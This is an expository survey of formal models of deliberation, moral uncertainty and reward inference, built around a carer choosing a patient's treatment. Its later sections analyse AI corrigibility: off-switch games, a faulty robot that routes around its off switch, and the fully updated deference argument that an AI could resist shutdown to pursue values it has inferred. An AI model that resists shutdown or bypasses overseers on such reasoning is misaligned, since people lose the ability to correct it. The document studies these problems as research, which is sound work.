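Hay and colleagues derive the transition probabilities from a joint probability distribution over the utilities of the options and the results of all possible computations. They prove that the expected number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. For a carer with a belief of 0.6, knowing the truth would raise the expected reward from 6 to 10, a gain of 4. If each hour of thought lowers the reward by 0.5, an optimal carer will think for at most 4/0.5 = 8 hours on average.

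A particular deliberation can last much longer. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. Each simulated success of the second option doubles the odds that its success rate is two thirds, and each failure halves them. Successes and failures can keep cancelling out, so there is no fixed limit on how long the agent can think, although it is certain to stop eventually.

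*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes that finding the optimal policy is usually too hard. A common shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues show that this shortcut tends to end computation too early. The carer made this mistake by valuing each consultation with an unreliable relative separately.

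Godara and Alemán add a state for unfinished planning. In their test problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options that succeed at unknown rates. Its planning-belief is the part of the tree of possible futures that it has worked out so far. It can extend the tree by one action and that action's possible results, with a penalty for each extension. Where the tree ends, the agent assumes it will stick with whichever option looks best. If that option has succeeded three times in four and six rounds remain, the agent estimates its success rate at ⅔ and expects ⅔ × 6 = 4 successes. The agent works backwards through the tree to compare its present choices. Extending the tree can change its choice even though it has learned nothing new about the options.

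Godara and Alemán prove that, in this problem, an optimal agent thinks before an action only when the thinking will change that action. An agent can follow this rule only if it can predict what its computations will produce, as it can when it extends a tree using known rules.

Much of this carries over to the carer's hour of thought. Thinking takes time, the carer must eventually stop, and the carer gains nothing by settling questions that couldn't affect the treatment. A half-finished argument can be part of the state, just as a half-finished tree can. But the carer can't predict where the argument will lead, so an hour that ends by confirming the original choice may still have been worthwhile.

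More importantly, Hay and colleagues could build a known relation between simulations and the truth into their model, but no one knows how finding a moral argument convincing relates to its conclusion being true.

### Being persuaded and being right

Suppose the carer is about to read an argument that mobility matters more. From past experience with similar arguments, the carer expects to find it persuasive with probability 0.72. With a starting belief of 0.6 in hypothesis A (mobility), three different observation models give this figure:

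| Chance of persuasion if A is true | Chance of persuasion if B is true | Belief in A after being persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Being persuaded is evidence for A in the first row, no evidence in the second, and evidence against A in the third. The carer's record of being persuaded isn't enough to tell these models apart without other evidence of when the conclusions were true.

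The carer may also end up far more confident than the evidence warrants. In the first row, a carer who isn't persuaded should lower the belief to 0.43, and one who is persuaded should raise it to 0.67. If the persuaded carer raises it to 0.95 instead, the average belief afterwards is 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.43 = 0.80, but Bayes' rule requires 0.6. A psychologist could still predict these changes correctly.

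Arguments create a further problem because, unlike answers, they don't seem to depend on chance. A relative who said "mobility" could have said "pain relief", but a valid argument could not have been invalid. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that Bayesian testing requires each hypothesis to assign probabilities to the possible observations. If a proof shows that a principle has an absurd consequence, the proof is valid whether A or B is true, so its validity has probability 1 under both hypotheses and can't change the odds. Many philosophers also think that basic moral principles are necessarily true or necessarily false. If so, one of the carer's hypotheses may describe no possible world, and it is unclear what would be likely if it were true.

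*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical example of the same difficulty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This claim follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every true mathematical claim does in classical logic. Probability theory requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfectly coherent Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating the digit.

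Such an agent would have no use for reflection that only draws out the consequences of what it already believes, because its meta-state would never change. To represent the carer's hour of thought, a modeller has to allow beliefs that are not yet fully coherent.

### Betting on unproved claims

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who gives it a probability of 50% will buy or sell shares at 50 cents. A theorem prover gradually adds to a list of proved statements. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits against its prices while risking only a limited loss.

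*Logical Induction* (2016), the full account, proves that a computable reasoner of this kind exists for any such theorem prover. The reasoner can assign probabilities to claims such as the twin prime conjecture and the results of long computations. If there is no quick way to calculate a distant digit of π, the reasoner will learn to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%, because traders could exploit it if it kept missing a pattern like that.

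Part of this approach also works for moral claims. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes a trader who holds one share in each of two claims. Once a proof shows that the claims can't both be true, the two shares are worth at most $1 together. Suppose the carer is 0.7 confident that a patient's own choice must always prevail, and 0.6 confident that carers must always relieve severe pain. The carer then realises that these principles conflict when a patient in severe pain refuses treatment, so the two probabilities must fall to a total of at most 1. Logic alone doesn't determine which should fall, or by how much.

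The analogy fails for learning from experience. A trader who notices that conjectures of a certain kind usually turn out to be true makes money as the proofs arrive, but no proof will ever show whether mobility matters more than comfort. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if a claim can be neither proved nor refuted, its price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The carer's opinion might therefore converge too, but this would not be evidence that it was close to the truth.

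Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm's belief updates are not very transparent. The algorithm offers a standard for a whole course of reasoning, but it doesn't give a modeller the likelihood of one particular argument.

### Trusting a later self or another person

Another way to avoid assigning likelihoods to arguments is to treat one's future opinion as expert advice. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle of this kind in 1984, known as Reflection:

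P_today(A | P_tomorrow(A) = p) = p

If the carer learned today that tomorrow's belief in A would be 0.9, the carer should adopt 0.9 at once. Garrabrant and colleagues list a related requirement, self-trust, among their desirable properties. Someone thinking about a hard problem should expect their later beliefs about it to be more accurate than their current ones.

Reflection implies that today's belief should equal the average of tomorrow's possible beliefs. The carer who is at 0.6 and expects an average of 0.80 after reading the argument violates it. The carer could raise today's belief to 0.80, or decide that tomorrow's opinion won't deserve full trust, as people reasonably do about opinions they expect to form when drunk. The violation shows that something is wrong, but choosing between these responses requires judging how reliable the carer's own reasoning is.

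Testimony avoids the problem with necessary truths. An adviser's verdict could have been different, even when the question has only one possible answer. We can therefore estimate how often the adviser is right about such questions, just as we might trust a mathematician's report of a theorem we can't follow. The philosopher Alison Hills objects that someone who merely defers to others lacks moral understanding. Her objection matters for a person's moral development, but less for a carer who has to choose a treatment soon.

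The adviser's reliability is harder to measure, because we can count how often advisers agree but not how often they are right. Two independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, and so will two who are each wrong 90% of the time.

### The price of a moral answer

If we assume a figure for how reliable moral advice is, we can calculate its value in the same way as the value of the relative's answer. MacAskill and colleagues do this for what they call moral information, which is anything, such as an experience, argument or intuition, that should change a person's beliefs about a fundamental moral question.

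In their main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. A malaria charity can provide one extra year of healthy human life for $100, or 100,000 years in total. A campaign for cage-free eggs can spare 3,800 hens a year in a cage for the same $100. The head is 99% sure that this has no value, but gives 1% credence to the view that each hen's year outside a cage is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If that view is right, giving the $10 million to the campaign would be worth 3.8 million healthy human years, so its expected value is 38,000 years. Without further information, the head should give the money to the malaria charity.

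If the head could learn the truth for certain, there would be a 1% chance of switching to the campaign and gaining 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through the malaria charity. If the head had to pay for the information out of the $10 million, it would be worth spending up to 27% of that money.

The head might instead study the philosophical literature and follow the majority view. Its value depends heavily on how often that view is right:

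| Reliability of the majority view | Chance that it favours the hens | Credence in the hens' view if it does | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | Nothing |

If philosophers are right 70% of the time, the head would fund the malaria charity whatever they concluded. The break-even point is about 73%. Whether they are right 70% or 90% of the time therefore makes a difference of more than $2 million here, and no one knows how to settle that question.

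In MacAskill and colleagues' second example, Sophie has forty years to divide between studying ethics and working. She can become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30% each, or join a charity and save 100 lives in developing countries. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family count a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% confident that they count equally. Law then has an expected value of 660 units, and charity work 595. Learning the truth would be worth 0.05 × (10,000 − 660) = 467 units, so she should be willing to study for up to sixteen years if doing so would settle the question. MacAskill and colleagues don't recommend that she study that long, since a few years might teach her most of what she needs.

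MacAskill and colleagues suggest using past experience to estimate how useful more study would be. Someone can count the months they have spent on ethical research and the times it changed their view, and estimate how much difference the changes made. Christian Tarsney objected that frequent changes might show overconfidence rather than learning. MacAskill and colleagues reply that overconfidence can also stop people from changing their minds when they should, and that study exposes people to more arguments.

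That is a reason to study ethics, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem. The carer can use a record of past changes to estimate that the next argument has a 72% chance of success, but not to determine which row of the persuasion table applies. MacAskill and colleagues ask people to count only warranted changes, which requires already being able to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones.

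### How children acquire values

Psychologists can study how values change without deciding which changes are improvements. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how a child learns to weigh different people's welfare. Each person has weights on six principles: concern for oneself, for relatives, for one's group, for everyone, for people who return favours, and for members of a wider cooperative community. The weight that person i gives to the welfare of another person j is

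α_ij = φ_ij + Σ_p w_p f_p(i, j)

where w_p is the weight on principle p, f_p is 1 if the principle applies to the pair and 0 if it doesn't, and φ_ij is any special feeling i has for j.

The child first infers other people's weights from their choices, using Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann formula. The model is hierarchical, so the child also learns each group's average weights. Individuals vary around that average, and watching one member therefore gives some information about the rest. In simulations with twenty people, a learner who mostly saw relatives and members of its own group quickly inferred their weights but remained unsure about the other group's.

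The observation model is clear up to this point because people's values affect what they do, but knowing what others value doesn't determine what the child should value. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore use a different rule for changes in the child's own weights. In "external alignment", the child moves towards the weights of the people she cares about. The rule minimises the squared differences between her weights and theirs, each multiplied by how much she values the person. Suppose she values her mother at 0.9 and a neighbour at 0.3, and their weights for group loyalty are 0.8 and 0.4. If we ignore the requirement that all her weights add up to one, her own weight for group loyalty becomes (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4)/1.2 = 0.7. Her new loyalty makes her care about more members of the group, whose values then influence her.

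In "internal alignment", people change their principles to fit their feelings about a particular person. For example, a father who regards gay people as outsiders may learn that his child is gay. To make his principles consistent with his love for the child, he can put less weight on group membership and more on concern for everyone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that he could also redefine the group to include his child, or love the child less.

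These rules define a transition from one set of values to the next, which the carer's hour of thought lacked. But they work the same way for good and bad influences, so admiring a demagogue can narrow a person's concern just as admiring a saint can broaden it. In the simulations, hating one person could make a learner care less about that person's whole group. The model may help predict what a patient will come to value, but the evidence for it comes from simulations, and it has no term for whether her new values are better supported than her old ones.

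### Credences that depend on the situation

Reflection can also lead someone to trust a theory more in some situations than in others. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, propose adjusting the credence in each theory separately for each available action. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. It can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a large stock of insulin in another. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rule that it must rescue anyone in immediate danger.

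The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, which the robot has little time or computing power to predict. Szabo and Modgil therefore give utilitarianism's judgement of the left room a reliability score of 0.1, and every other judgement a score of 1. One method multiplies each theory's credence by its score and rescales the products to sum to one, which reduces the credence in utilitarianism for the left room to 0.06/0.46 = 0.13. Another takes the smaller of each theory's score and credence before rescaling, which gives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Under both methods, the credence in utilitarianism for the right room stays at 0.6.

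If utilitarianism values the left room at 1 and the right at 0, while the rule values them at 0 and 3, the second method gives the left room 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would do the same under the original credences, which give the rooms 0.6 and 1.2.

A second version of the example shows a more surprising effect. Here the alternative to ordinary utilitarianism follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. Both theories now prefer the left room:

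| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Value under ordinary utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Value under the mixed theory | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credences, in the same order | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot chooses the right room, although both theories rank it lower. Szabo and Modgil compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. They say that each department at Berkeley admitted women at a higher rate than men, but women's overall admission rate was lower because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. They argue that the robot's choice is likewise acceptable once we consider the context.

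The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. In the Bellman equation, the agent uses the same belief to evaluate every action, so an action that is better under every hypothesis always has the higher average. Szabo and Modgil's adjusted credences differ between actions, so they can't all represent how likely the robot thinks each theory is to be correct. They work more like ratings of how well the robot can apply each theory. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people adjust their credences in these ways, or that agents should.

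A meta-MDP can represent the robot's problem without changing its credences. The robot doubts its forecast of the blockade, and the estimated value of the insulin should reflect that doubt. If the doubt halves the value of the left room under both theories, to 0.5 and 2, the mixed theory now prefers the right room. With the original credences, the averages are 1.1 for the left room and 1.2 for the right. The robot still saves the patient, but the theories no longer both oppose doing so.

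## What if the hypotheses or the prior are wrong?

In the treatment example, the right reward function has always been on the carer's list. The carer didn't know whether the patient mainly wanted mobility (A) or relief from pain (B), but one of the two was true. Suppose instead that she mainly wants to go home, and call this hypothesis C. The carer has never thought of it, so b(C) = 0, and Bayes' rule gives

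b_o(C) = 0 × P(o | C) / Σ_θ' b(θ') P(o | θ') = 0

If the carer's only hypotheses are that the patient wants mobility or that she wants pain relief, no observation can make the carer consider a third. If she packs her suitcase every morning, the carer can only ask whether people who want mobility are more likely to do that than people who want pain relief.

### Settling on the best of a bad list

Suppose the carer offers physiotherapy every day and expects the patient to agree 80% of the time under A and 30% of the time under B. In fact she agrees 60% of the time, because she thinks cooperative patients get home sooner. After 100 days she has agreed 60 times and refused 40 times, which multiplies the odds on A by

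(0.8/0.3)^60 × (0.2/0.7)^40 ≈ 6,200

The carer started with a belief of 0.6 in A and now has a belief of 0.9999, although A is false.

The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly mild conditions, a Bayesian whose list of hypotheses omits the truth ends up believing the listed hypothesis that predicts the evidence best. This is the hypothesis with the highest average log-likelihood, Σ_o p(o) log P(o | θ), where p(o) is the true frequency of each observation. Here the average is −0.78 for A and −0.87 for B, so the carer became sure of A. If the patient had agreed less than 56% of the time, the carer would have become just as sure of B.

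Rewards don't appear in that formula, so the hypothesis that predicts best may lead to a bad choice. Suppose the patient wants to go home. Treatment x restores movement but requires months in hospital, so it is worth 0 to her. Treatment y is a course of tablets she can take with her, and is worth 8. The carer gives x and expects a reward of almost 10, but the true reward is 0. Hypothesis B predicted her behaviour less well than hypothesis A, but a carer who believed B would have given her y.

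A small prior probability for C would have prevented this. When evidence is plentiful, leaving a hypothesis out does far more harm than underrating it. The evidence from the same 100 days favours C over A by a factor of about 35,000, so a carer who had given C a prior probability of only 0.001 would now believe it with probability 0.98.

Even a complete list of candidate reward functions isn't enough if the observation model is wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, for a very wide class of behavioural models used to infer rewards, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy, the discount factor or the transition probabilities can remove any guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how large the errors in the inferred reward usually are.

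### The off-switch game

A wrong belief does less damage if someone can stop the agent before it acts. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study when an agent has a reason to allow this. A robot wants to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know how much utility, U, an action would give them. It can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

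Suppose the action's value U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the person always judges correctly, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to it being negative.

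Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

which is more than 2 only when ε is below 0.4. As the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, it tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Deferring is better if ε is below |
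|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10ε | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10ε | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10ε | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10ε | Never |

When the robot leans towards acting, it defers only if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the robot is certain, it has no reason to defer to a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) its slope. The gain from deferring is

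Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(override)

where an override is any decision by the person that goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if a random event, such as lightning, overrode it equally often. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when the person's decisions depend more closely on U. It vanishes as σ approaches zero.

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely uncertain, because such a robot would be bad at choosing which action to propose.

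Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that deferring is different from learning. In the example above, suppose ε = 0.45. If the person says no, the robot's belief that the action is good falls from 0.6 to 0.55, so a robot that could listen and then decide for itself would still act, and listening wouldn't lower its expected reward. But a robot that defers has to obey the "no", which lowers its expected reward from 2 to 1.5. Good's theorem about free information therefore doesn't imply that a robot will defer.

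Even a small error rate in the human's answers can make asking worse than acting at once. In one of Neth's examples, a robot is considering whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's worth to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. The robot should therefore book without asking if her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

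Neth adds that Good's theorem requires an agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical machine can malfunction, so an advanced agent would probably not be certain of this. In some situations, it should then refuse free information.

### Confident and mistaken

The figures in the table are the robot's expectations. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents the robot's uncertainty by letting Nature draw U from a probability distribution. If the robot's belief doesn't match the true distribution, the robot may act when it should defer. Suppose that the person errs 10% of the time, and that such actions are good only 30% of the time but the robot believes they are good 95% of the time. The robot acts at once and expects 9. The true expected value of acting is 3 − 7 = −4, while deferring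 would have been worth 3 − 1 = 2.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can have this effect. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game. The robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates the risky route's value as 2 + 52θ.

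A faulty robot thinks the risky route is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that route whatever the human tells it about θ. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These losses contribute −2.5 to the expected value, and no game can earn more than 2, so the human loses on average with any strategy.

Adding an off switch to the risky route doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. If the designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can order the safe route and shut down any robot that takes the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a path that avoids the switch, it takes that path, and the game again has a negative value.

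The designers might try to remove this incentive by giving the robot, when it shuts down, the reward it would otherwise have expected. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases that reward, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

Carey concludes that the theorem about deferring is no substitute for a working off switch. The theorem assumes that the prior and the reward function contain no serious errors, but people want an off switch in case such errors exist. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, that works even if the rest of the program is faulty, and that the robot has no incentive to remove. Carey thinks designers could build such a system within the same framework, so the objection is to relying on reward uncertainty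 alone.

### An agent that has finished updating

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that reward uncertainty gives an agent only a temporary reason to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument with three initially equally likely utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. The AI begins to pursue U₁. When it sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, it infers that U₁ is wrong and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of ½ each.

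Suppose the best compromise between U₂ and U₃ is worth 5 under either. Humans know which one is correct and would achieve 7 if the AI shut down. The AI then prefers shutting down to the compromise, even though humans are less capable than it is. But it could also prevent the shutdown, study the humans until it knows which utility function is correct, and then pursue that one. If this is worth 10, the AI will resist shutdown.

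The off-switch game leads to the same conclusion if the robot can disable the switch, study the person and then decide for itself. If its final decision is wrong with probability δ, this option is worth 6 − 10δ, which is better than deferring when δ < ε. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such other sources of information.

If the AI's list includes the truth and its observation model is correct, this is good for the humans by their own standards, since they get 10 instead of 7. Arbital accepts that a prior which reliably led to the right values would remove most of the need for an off switch. The danger is that the AI may converge on something else, as the carer did with A. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure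 only which colour that is. It is uncertain about human preferences, but not about whether humans want the paperclips.

One possible fix is to make the AI believe that it can't learn the correct utility function by watching people. According to Arbital, this would also remove the AI's reason to defer to them. The AI shuts down only because it expects people to pursue the correct function, and if they do, their behaviour is evidence about what that function is.

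The designers want an AI that believes its own reasoning will reach the wrong answer even after it has considered all the evidence, including humans' attempts to shut it down. Arbital offers no worked-out way to represent this belief. Ordinary Bayesian agents expect their updated beliefs to be the best available guide.

Reward uncertainty may still be useful despite this argument, because an agent that has much to learn, and can't easily learn it without people's cooperation, may defer for a long time. But its willingness to defer depends on the same prior whose errors the off switch is supposed to protect against.

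### What obedience costs

A designer could avoid all of this by making the robot obey every order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much reward this would lose. In the paper's model, a human orders an action at each step, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The human knows the reward function but sometimes gives bad orders. The robot treats past orders as evidence about the reward function and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

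If its model is correct, this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better if the human isn't perfectly rational. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying. But those mistakes also make the evidence noisier, so the gain takes longer to appear.

A robot that infers what the human wants can do worse than one that always obeys if its model omits something the human cares about. Milli and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of an action's features. Suppose a robot knows two features, and three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on them. Whatever the weights are, the second action can't be strictly better than both the others. The robot therefore never follows an order to take it, although the human may have a good reason involving a third feature. In simulations with ten actions and ten features,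 robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but still outperformed robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, but checks for each one whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. A robot that uses the weights under which the orders are most likely should almost always pass, because nearly every order is optimal under some set of weights. If it fails too often, its features are probably wrong, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

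The carer could have used a similar check. Under A, the patient should have agreed about 80 times in 100, with a standard deviation of 4. She agreed 60 times, which is five standard deviations too few. Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses with one another, so it doesn't show that they all predict badly.

Carey replies that the test for missing features can fail too. Suppose a robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order perfectly and passes the test, but always carries out the bad version.

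### When neither side sees everything

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep a perfectly rational human and a correct prior. In their main example, an AI has some code for deleting files and can see whether it is legacy or modern code. Only the human knows which version of the operating system her computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

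| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average reward is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. In the best plan, the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits when it has modern code, which raises the average reward to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The human follows the same rule in both plans. The whole gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which is worth 3. She would have blocked it because she can't see which type of code the AI has.

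Garber and colleagues prove that if the human has all the AI's relevant information, there is an optimal plan in which the AI always waits. If the AI has all the human's relevant information, there is one in which it never does. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI wait less often. In a second version of the game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and there are two types of code:

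| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always wait, which gives an average reward of 1. If she can see the full number, the AI should run type A code without asking and wait only when the code is type B. She can then block type B code on version 1.0 and allow it on the other two versions, which raises the average to 4/3.

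Letting the AI send a few messages can also make it defer less, although an AI that can communicate everything it has seen can always defer. In these games the AI bypasses the human because doing so improves the result for her. But someone who saw only that the AI ran the code without asking couldn't tell whether it had useful private information or a sign error.

### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

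The carer may eventually think of C, perhaps because a nurse mentions that the patient keeps talking about her garden. Economists call this growing awareness. In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it, reverse Bayesianism, which reduces the probabilities of the old possibilities by the same factor to make room for the new one, so their ratios stay the same. If the carer starts with 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B and gives C a probability of 0.25, the others fall to 0.45 and 0.30, and their ratio is still 1.5.

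The rule doesn't determine how much probability C should get. The carer also has to decide whether C is a new possibility or a special case of an old one. If the patient wants to walk only so that she can go home, C was previously part of A, and its 0.25 should come entirely from A's probability. That leaves 0.35 for the rest of A ("wants mobility for its own sake"), which is now less likely than B at 0.40. The ratio of A as a whole, including C, to B stays the same.

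The carer's meta-MDP can't include this discovery as a transition, because its meta-states are probability distributions over the hypotheses already on its list. If the list contains only A and B, a belief that gives C a probability of 0.25 is not one of these states. To add that state, the modeller must describe C, assign rewards to the treatments under it and specify how likely each observation would be. A modeller who can do this has already thought of C and can put it on the list. An outsider can write a model in which the carer discovers C next week, but the carer can't use that model to plan before discovering C.

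The carer can still reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose this hypothesis starts at 0.1, with the rest divided between A and B in the same ratio as before, and crudely predicts that the patient will agree to physiotherapy half the time. If the patient agrees on 60 of 100 days, that record is about 4,700 times as likely under "something else" as under A. The carer's belief in "something else" then exceeds 0.99, so the carer knows that the list was inadequate.

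This doesn't tell the carer which treatment to give. "Something else" has no reward function, so the modeller has to make up a value for each treatment, or for looking for a better explanation. In later work, Karni and Vierø allow for people who expect to discover things they can't yet describe and attach a value to such discoveries. That value expresses an attitude towards the unknown and can't depend on what the discovery turns out to be.

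### Wishes that no reward function expresses

Some preferences are missing from the list even if it contains every possible reward function R(s, a). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. In one example, a robot on a grid should "always move the same direction", but any direction will do. In another, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state.

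We can turn the second example into a wish that the patient might have. She wants to exercise once a day, either in the morning or in the evening, and doesn't mind which. Let r₁ be the reward for what she does in the morning and r₂ the reward for what she does in the evening. Whatever numbers we choose,

[r₁(exercise) + r₂(rest)] + [r₁(rest) + r₂(exercise)] = [r₁(exercise) + r₂(exercise)] + [r₁(rest) + r₂(rest)]

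The left side adds up the rewards of the two plans she wants, and the right side adds up the rewards of the two she doesn't. Since the totals are equal, the two plans on the left can't both be better than the two on the right. Discounting the evening's reward doesn't change this.

A carer who considers only reward functions of this kind therefore gives her actual wish a probability of zero, whatever the prior. The modeller can fix this by recording in the state whether she exercised in the morning. The reward can then be 1 for resting in the evening after morning exercise, or for exercising in the evening after morning rest. But the carer cannot learn that she cares about the morning unless the modeller has already realised that it matters.

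Abel and colleagues also tested how often tasks have no suitable reward function. They generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. In nearly all the settings they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them. A carer who found reward numbers that fitted the patient's wishes in hospital might therefore need different ones once the patient went home.

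## Can these models be solved, and what can be done without them?

If the carer has a complete list of reward hypotheses and a correct observation model, the Bellman equation over states and beliefs defines the best plan, but that plan still has to be computed.

### How fast the beliefs multiply

The treatment example was easy partly because every relative was equally reliable. The carer's belief then depends only on how many more relatives have said "A" than "B", so questioning up to ten of them can lead to at most 21 different beliefs. Suppose instead that the ten people differ in how often they are right. Each has said "A", said "B" or not yet spoken, which makes 3^10 = 59,049 combinations, and almost every one may give a different belief. With twenty people there are about 3.5 billion combinations. A planner has to consider each of these beliefs together with each possible physical state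 of the patient.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that this growth is hard to avoid in general. Ordinary MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. If the agent can't fully observe the state, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Most computer scientists believe that the worst cases of such problems take exponential time. Even after unlimited precomputation, there is most likely no efficient way to carry out an optimal policy.

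If the agent gets no observations, the problem is NP-complete, which is probably easier than PSPACE-complete but still intractable. A carer who can see the patient's physical condition but can learn nothing about her wishes faces an easier problem, because averaging the rewards gives an ordinary MDP.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that, in the worst case, a hidden goal is no easier to plan around than a hidden position, even though the goal stays the same throughout. In their hidden-goal MDPs, an assistant sees the state of the world and everything a person does, but not her goal. Finding the assistant's best policy is PSPACE-complete even when every action's effect is certain.

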